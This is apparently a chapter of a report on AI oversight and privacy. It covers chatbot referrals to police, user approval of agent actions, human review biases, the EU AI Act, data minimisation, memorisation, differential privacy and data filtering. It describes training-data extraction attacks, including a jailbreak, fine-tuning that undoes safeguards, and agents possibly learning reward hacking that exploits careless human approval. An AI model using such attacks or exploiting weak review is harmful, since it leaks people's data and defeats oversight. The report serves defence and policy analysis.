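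After the ban, Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account, which O'Leary says OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. According to NPR, the court documents show that she used the same device. The plaintiffs allege that between June 2025 and February 2026 she asked more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying her guns, and that ChatGPT treated them as routine. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's reply that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help.

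That reply supports OpenAI's claim about how it trained the model but raises a question about monitoring. It is very unusual for a model to refuse one person's prompts 1,800 times, and counting refusals is about the simplest check a firm can run on an account.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Under the old criteria, it counted against a referral if the user had not stated a target, means and time. The new criteria recognise that a user may plan violence without discussing these details with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems raise alerts.

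She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. If they were in force before the shooting, rereading old bans under them could have produced a referral in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked for such a review in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. Any firm that lowers its threshold for referral should review its past flags without being asked.

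Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that a warning from OpenAI might have shown officers that they needed to intervene.

OpenAI now refers far more people to law enforcement. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the typical number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company made more than 200 in that quarter alone. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen at least 25-fold. Rijo complains that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. A baseline would still not show how many referrals were justified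 or how many dangerous users the company failed to refer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, and those are the most important figures for it to include.

More referrals also send more innocent people's private conversations to the police. If the invented assistant's reviewers referred only one in ten of the 81 harmful conversations that reach them each day, they would still send the police about 3,000 names a year, and many of those people would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for users' privacy when staff pressed for more referrals. The law professor Michael Geist argues for transparency instead in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). The two are compatible, though, and outsiders can't judge a firm's referral threshold unless it publishes the criteria and the results. Canada's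 AI safety institute had obtained access to OpenAI's protocols by April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

In December 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, it has no legal duty to warn the police. If the court agrees, referring such cases to the police will remain purely a matter of self-regulation.

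### Approving what an agent does

A firm that offers an agent can involve the user in three main ways. The agent can ask for approval before every step, ask only before risky steps, or carry on while the user watches and can interrupt.

People stop reading approval requests when a system asks before every step, roughly as Claude Code originally did, so this approach is less safe than it looks. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests, and cited approval fatigue as a reason for handing many of these decisions to a classifier.

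Both careful and careless users can have high approval rates. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. To tell these users apart, a firm has to know how many harmful requests each one stops.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do harm. The user reads a fifth of the requests, chosen more or less at random, and spots 90% of the harmful ones among them. The share of harmful requests that the user stops is

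0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

About eight of the ten harmful actions go ahead with the user's approval. Teaching the user to recognise every harmful request would raise the share of harmful actions stopped only to 20%, because the user never looks at 800 of the requests.

If the agent asks only about risky steps, the user can stop more harmful requests without reading more. Suppose software picks out 200 of the 1,000 requests, and these include 83% of the harmful ones, the share of real oversteps that Claude Code's two-stage classifier caught. If the user reads all 200, no more than before, and still spots 90% of the harmful requests among them, the user stops 0.83 × 0.9, or 75%, of all harmful requests. But if the user comes to read only a fifth of these requests as well, the share falls to 15%, which is worse than when the agent asked about everything.

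The firm then has to decide which steps are risky. In *VITAL*, a framework for testing agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) recommend judging risk by how independently the agent acts, whether anyone can undo its actions, how easily people can trace them, and what they could do to patients. They add two rules that would also be useful outside medicine. First, a firm should rate an agent by everything it could reach with its tools and passwords if a control failed, not only by what it normally does. Second, it should rate the risk before counting human review as a safeguard, then test the review like any other control. Otherwise the firm may call an agent low-risk because a person checks its work, without finding out whether those checks are effective. The team based the framework on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts and applied it to four kinds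 of task, but has not yet shown that different assessors would reach the same ratings.

Products increasingly let users set some of these limits themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run continuously, each with its own computer. Users write rules about what their agent may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Sensible rules save users' attention, but a user who writes an overly permissive rule approves in advance every action it covers.

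In the third arrangement, the user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Users seem to move towards this as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may mean they supervise more skilfully, or only that they give the agent harder work.

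Interrupting works when harm builds up slowly or the user can undo it, as with a draft heading in the wrong direction. It gives little protection against a database deletion that finishes before the user can read the command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also points out that agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can follow, so a user watching the screen may still not understand what is happening.

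### How well people judge an AI's answers

The 90% in these calculations is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Even people who read an AI's work are often poor at finding its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

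The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time with the model's help. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and they ended up with the right answer to 72 of these 192 questions (38%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer when the participant asked.

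Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did improve it on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones that matter to an overseer. The comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

Participants in the second experiment had much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the participants read an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without help from other AI systems. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

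The participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of the model's claims made people trust its conclusion. The effect also appeared among later recruits, who earned $15 extra for each correct answer.

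A separate group of ten people worked without an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered the others' scores, but the results suggest that choosing the right overseer may matter more than giving an average one better tools.

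These experiments used old models, questions with only two answers and people with little relevant expertise. An engineer checking code in a familiar language should do better. But the participants also had 20 minutes for each question, and hardly anyone spends that long on an agent's request. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that people had probably outperformed the model partly because they had knowledge it lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

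Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to make decisions less accurate but improve the quality of created content. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The overall loss did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it may not apply to current systems.

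Oversight may still be useful despite these results, because it can have more modest aims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better with the AI than either would alone. The meta-analysis is mainly about the third. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be useful if they stop the one action in 10,000 that would wipe a company's records. Experiments in which the AI is wrong a quarter of the time can't show whether people would notice such a rare error.

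Reviewers of alerts may have the opposite problem. When 98% of a monitor's alerts are false, reviewers learn to distrust it and may dismiss a real case out of habit. Recchia and colleagues did not test this situation, so a firm should measure wrongful dismissals and wrongful approvals separately.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person needs to know the task, keep track of what the agent is doing and stay alert. All three depend on practice, which the person loses when the agent does the work.

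In her 1983 research on industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automatic system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare emergency it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this among programmers who supervise coding agents. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. People who are new to a task may never acquire the skill to do it themselves.

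They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make users even less careful. This would be a form of reward hacking that exploits careless human review.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up. They agree that clearer explanations and better logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and an explanation can itself persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

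Their argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is indirect. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and short studies, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether the same people catch fewer of an agent's harmful actions after a year of supervising it. A firm with many long-standing users could measure this fairly easily.

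### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for the firms that build agents and the organisations that use them. Several change the approval request. The software can ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or ask what evidence would change their mind. It can present related changes together once they are finished, so that users judge a whole piece of work instead of 40 fragments. It can also automatically check anything that doesn't need human judgement.

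Employers can limit how long anyone supervises an agent, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the task without AI. They can also make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it, because a programmer with a deadline that evening, for example, may find it hard to refuse a command that would finish the job.

Few of these remedies have strong evidence that they work for agents. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. Giving them an AI-written list of points to check did not help, and it made the first group of recruits slightly less accurate. Offering a bonus made no detectable difference in the first experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, which gives firms competing for customers a reason to avoid them.

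The most useful item on their list may be the canary, a known error that the firm plants to see whether the overseer catches it. Canaries let the firm measure how often errors are caught instead of assuming it, though they don't directly improve anyone's judgement. If a firm plants 100 harmful requests in a safe test environment and users stop 18, the true rate at which users stop such requests is probably between 12% and 27%, and the firm knows it can't rely on approval alone. It can then try a remedy and plant another 100 to see whether the rate improves.

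Firms can also track how long users take over each decision. If users take no longer over a complicated request than over a simple one, they probably aren't reading either request. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Staff who know their employer times them can also learn to wait ten seconds before clicking "approve".

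### Staged review of acne prescriptions in Utah

A firm can also start by having a human approve every action, then relax this requirement as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample each week. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

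The short list limits the damage a wrong choice can do, even if the physician is not paying attention. The strictest review comes at the start, when the least is known about how the system behaves with real patients. It ends after 100 patients, so the physician has less time to tire of approving.

The numbers are small, though. By the rule of three, 100 error-free prescriptions rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out only those above 0.6%. The weekly samples that follow may reveal little, since if one prescription in 200 were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain an error in only about one week in ten. That would not be acceptable for a drug that can kill, though it may be for a skin cream.

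The biases described above can also affect the physician's approvals, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may simply agree with it. A firm that copies this design could have the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two. It should also decide in advance how many errors would send the system back to the previous stage, because otherwise the review loosens over time regardless of what the physician finds.

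### What the EU AI Act requires

Human oversight will be mandatory for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what it does. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

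These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

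The law is clearer about what overseers must be able to do than about whether people can do it. A provider can add a stop button and explain automation bias in the manual, and the overseer may still approve everything. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. Testing whether overseers catch planted errors would give much better evidence of compliance than an organisation chart that names an overseer.

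Article 14 also does not cover most of the oversight described in this section, because a general chatbot or coding agent counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the Act's listed uses or somebody adapts it for one. The firm therefore usually decides for itself how much time, training and authority to give the staff who read a chatbot's alerts or the programmers who approve an agent's commands.

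## Reducing the data a model is trained on

A model can't repeat someone's phone number from its training data if the number was never there. Leaving personal data out of the training text, which European law calls data minimisation, prevents leaks that monitors and reviewers would otherwise have to catch as they happen. Some developers now apply the same idea to dangerous knowledge, for example by removing texts on how viruses become more infectious.

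### What the law asks for

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. This is easy to apply to an online shop, which needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel but not their date of birth. The purpose of a language model is much vaguer. The course chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models* notes that developers often design these models for general use, so people adapt them to tasks nobody anticipated. Nobody can say whether a particular forum post was necessary to train a model that will write both poems and tax software. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, it could exclude nearly every web page or none.

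The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that minimisation allows training on large volumes of data but forbids processing personal data the developer doesn't need. Developers should assess what they need before they start collecting. A trillion words of filtered text may therefore comply while a small collection of posts from a medical forum does not. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that the public could comment on the draft until 30 October.

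Regulators are firmer about private messages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reveals that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from users' private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it would also affect people who had only written to someone with an agent.

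### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model contains only numbers, not personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects this as a general rule because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's weights, and it says regulators should judge each model separately.

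A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never qualify. Regulators have to consider every means of getting the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that only employees can reach may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

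The developer has to supply evidence that its measures worked. The EDPB lists the choice of sources, filtering, privacy-preserving training and tests against known attacks as evidence, but treats none of them as conclusive. Tests against known attacks, for example, don't show that a model would withstand other attacks. If a regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

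The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, added a more precise approach in July 2026. They suggest comparing what somebody could infer about John Smith from the published data with what they could infer from a version produced without his records. If the inference works equally well in both cases, it comes from knowledge about people in general and does not count against anonymity. If it works only when his records are included, the data relate to him. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model twice to make this comparison, but differential privacy, described below, puts a mathematical limit on the difference.

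### From choosing sources to answering deletion requests

A firm that trains or fine-tunes a model can reduce the personal data in it as follows.

1. Choose sources. Write down what the model is for and which sites it needs. The EDPB recommends leaving out sites that consist largely of sensitive data or are used mainly by children, as well as sites that try to block scrapers. The firm should also consider whether synthetic (artificially generated) data would do.
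2. Remove personal data. Software can find phone numbers and social security numbers by their format. It is much worse at finding a sentence such as "the baker's younger daughter lost her licence last spring", which identifies someone in a village without naming her.
3. Remove duplicates, including near-copies that differ only in a date or a page header.
4. Train, and record which version of the dataset went into which model. Without this record, the firm can't answer later questions about a particular person's data.
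5. Test for memorisation, meaning the storage of training passages in a form that the model can reproduce.
6. Answer deletion requests. Remove the person's data from the stored dataset, exclude them from future collection, and filter the current model's answers until a new model replaces it.

Filtering can still leave many items in the data. If a dataset contains 100 million phone numbers and the software finds 99% of them, a million remain. A firm should therefore report how many items its filter removed, and also how many it missed in a hand-checked sample.

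An output filter that blocks a common name blocks answers about everyone who shares that name, and a user may get around the filter by asking about "the mayor's brother" instead.

### How models memorise text and how testers measure it

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token. General patterns are enough for most text. For example, grammar alone narrows down what can follow "she has". But no pattern predicts the digits after "Anna's phone number is", so the model can only predict them correctly by storing them. Each further copy of the sentence pushes the weights in the same direction.

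Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorise more of their training data, that models are more likely to memorise passages that occur more often, and that longer prompts elicit more memorised text. In the same year, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models produced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that occurred once. Removing duplicates is therefore an unusually effective way to reduce memorisation, although it doesn't protect a person whose details the model memorised from a single page.

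The usual test for memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 passages drawn at random from a billion, and the model reproduces none. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the billion passages, or 300,000, could still be memorised, at 95% confidence. The test also misses passages the model reproduces with one word changed and private facts it states in a new sentence.

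Testers can get a more sensitive measure by planting canaries, or invented secrets. Before training, they add a sentence such as "the access code is 482915" to the data. Afterwards, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the million possible codes. If the true code ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it, because this would happen by chance only one time in a million. Testers can also plant some codes once and others 10 or 100 times to see how much repetition the model needs to memorise a code.

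### What attackers have extracted

A model can contain memorised text that ordinary testing does not reveal. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text instead, some of it copied exactly from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The model had rarely reproduced such text in ordinary use, so testing it with normal questions would have missed nearly all of it. Training the model to behave as an assistant had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

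Later models also memorised a great deal. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported attempts to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. They recovered about 77% of it nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without any jailbreak, and about 96% from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. The results show that the safeguards on commercial products did not reliably prevent extraction. They are weak evidence about whether a private person's single forum post could be extracted, because a famous novel appears online in many copies.

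### What differential privacy guarantees

Filters and tests can only make a leak less likely by an unknown amount. Differential privacy gives a number. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record removed. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and S any set of models that it might produce, such as all those that would reveal Anna's phone number. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

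P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose Anna's number is ten random digits and appears in only one record. A model trained without that record would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the number in one attempt. With the record included, the chance is at most 7.4 in 10 billion, plus δ. A 7.4-fold increase hardly matters when the starting probability is this small.

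It matters more for a yes-or-no question. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's post was in the training data of a model built from posts on an HIV forum. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise the attacker's odds from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, a confidence of 88%. Real attackers may learn much less.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest confidence for an attacker who starts at 50% |
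|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A firm that says it "uses differential privacy" should not be assumed to offer strong protection unless it also gives ε, which sets the strength of the formal guarantee. At ε = 8 that guarantee is very weak, although the training may still offer some practical protection.

Developers usually achieve the guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch of records. The training program calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size, to limit each record's effect. It then adds up the changes and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. Each training step weakens the guarantee, and the developer calculates the total ε from the amount of noise, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps.

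The limit holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented, because it follows from the training method rather than from tests. It assumes that the software adds the noise correctly. It covers only the data used in this kind of training, so if a firm later fine-tunes the model on customers' emails in the ordinary way, the limit does not protect those emails.

### VaultGemma and the cost in ability

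Google used the method to train a whole language model, *VaultGemma* (2025), which has 1 billion parameters. Its developers applied differential privacy from the start of pre-training, on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. They describe it as the largest openly released model trained this way at the time. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion. Under this guarantee, the chance of guessing Anna's number is at most about 8.5 in 10 billion. When testers gave *VaultGemma* the first 50 tokens of training passages, they detected no memorisation.

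A "record" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a person. If Anna's number appears in five sequences, the limits multiply, so ε for all five together is 10 and the largest factor is about 22,000 instead of 7.4. Removing duplicates therefore matters even with differential privacy, and a firm should always say what it counts as a record.

The method makes the model considerably less useful. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered about 11% of questions on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The gap was much smaller on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the model scored 68% and Gemma 3 1B scored 74%. The larger gap on trivia is expected, because training that hides the influence of single records also loses facts that only a few records contain. Thousands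 of documents show that a cup falls when somebody drops it, but only a few may mention who won a minor film award in 1974.

*VaultGemma* expects further research to narrow the gap. Until then, a firm is more likely to use differential privacy to fine-tune a model on sensitive data, such as hospital notes, than to train its main product. That can be sensible, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, not the web text used in the original training.

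Differential privacy also does not ensure that a model behaves well. It limits the influence of any one record, but dangerous knowledge usually comes from many. If 500 documents describe how to make a poison, the model can still learn what they have in common, just as it learns grammar. The invented assistant's owner could train it with a very small ε, and it could still help all 100 of the day's dangerous users.

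### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

To keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject, a developer has to remove nearly all the texts on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works for biological threats. It focused mainly on models with published weights, since users can strip out any refusals the developer has trained in.

The team first drew a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Software then flagged every training document that contained two or more of these terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller set used in the last phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from that set to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1%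 of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters.

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

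The filtered models also withstood tampering unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, but taught the filtered models none of the missing material.

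Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not much for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it for longer would cost little more, but argue that the real obstacle would be getting good data. The dataset and test they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Their argument is plausible but untested, because nobody knows how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

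A more basic limit of filtering is that a model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it in the conversation. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote when each came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An agent with a search tool can find such passages by itself. How much this helps an attacker is debatable. A person could run the same search, but a model may also explain and combine what it finds. A firm that keeps its weights private can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text by giving vetted biologists access to a database that other users can't reach.

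Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic text and sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it, and that being rude, unlike growing a virus, takes no precise knowledge. A firm shouldn't cite their results as evidence that filtering makes a model polite or honest.

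The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. Other work suggests that results depend heavily on how developers filter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its own filter lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. In 2026 Rathi and Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the subject to remove. The method worked better on larger models. It set back their largest model's learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. This is encouraging for larger models, but medicine is easier to mark off than "knowledge useful for weapons", which overlaps with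 vaccine research.

### Removing data after training

Developers often discover only after training a model that they should have left out some of the data. Training a new model without that data is the surest remedy, but doing so for a single deletion request may cost many millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

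Unlearning gives weaker assurance than filtering because of how a model stores what it learns. Training spreads a document's influence over a huge number of weights, which also serve other purposes, and everything the model learns afterwards builds on them. Nobody can find Anna's record in the weights and delete it, so most unlearning methods train the model further until it stops producing the unwanted answers. O'Brien and colleagues cite research suggesting that this often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. In the studies they review, attackers consistently undid these protections within a few hundred steps. Unlearning can also damage unrelated abilities.

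Filtering also gives an auditor more to check than unlearning does. A developer who filtered the data can show an auditor the dataset and the filter, and the auditor can search for what the filter missed. After unlearning, the developer can show only that the model didn't reveal the data under the attacks somebody tried. The ideal check would be to compare the model with one trained from scratch without the data, but a developer who had that second model would use it instead of the unlearned one.

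Regulators accept that this problem has no good solution. The EDPB states that developers currently can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. It mentions unlearning as a possible alternative to output filters or retraining if researchers find a version that guarantees deletion.

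## Limiting stored conversations and controlling access

Deleting a stored conversation is much easier than removing what a model learned from it, so a firm has the most control over its users' data before training. Any chat the firm keeps could leak, be read by a curious employee or end up in court. But monitors and reviewers need some of those chats to do their work, and firms have struggled to decide how long to keep them. Anthropic has changed its retention rules at least three times since August 2025.

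### A procedure for user data

1. State the purpose. Write down each reason for keeping conversations, such as showing users their history, investigating abuse or training the next model. A firm that keeps everything for "improving our services" can't say when it has finished with any of it.
2. Collect the minimum. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* recommends that organisations strip out names, addresses and financial details before text reaches the model. OpenAI released an open model for finding and redacting such details in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). If a task needs a name, software can swap in a placeholder and restore the name afterwards.
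3. Set a deletion date for every copy, including backups, analytics tables and files held by contractors. Software should delete them on that date without anyone having to remember.
4. Restrict and log staff access. Anthropic describes one such arrangement for business data in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and they cannot alter or suppress the log of their access. Someone outside the group should regularly compare that log with the alerts that justified each visit.
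5. Check that deletion happened. Ask each storage system for its oldest record, since anything past the limit is a failure. Then plant test conversations that contain a unique phrase, delete them as a user would, and search all of the firm's storage for the phrase after the deadline. This can reveal copies in systems that nobody had listed.

A firm that uses another company's model also has to check what that company stores. It can avoid this check by running an open model on its own computers, but then it has to do its own monitoring.

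### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Both companies use 30 days as their standard period, but how it applies depends on the product. In consumer apps, the companies have up to 30 days to erase a chat after the user deletes it, and they can keep chats that nobody deletes for years. When a business connects software to a model through an API, the 30 days start when the company receives the text. Anthropic keeps text from its strongest models for at least 30 days.

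Anthropic publishes its retention terms for consumers in *How long do you store my data?*, for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and for zero retention in *API and data retention*. OpenAI publishes its terms on more pages, including *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and, for zero retention, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The retention period given below for OpenAI's API comes from a list the company published in June 2025.

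| Type of use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, unless OpenAI has removed identifying details or the law requires longer |
| Business chat products | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | As the customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days |
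| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Zero retention | Nothing after the answer; not normally available for the strongest models | Nothing after the answer |
| Flagged or legally required material | Flagged text up to 2 years, its risk scores up to 7 years | Longer if security or the law requires it |

Both companies make exceptions to zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

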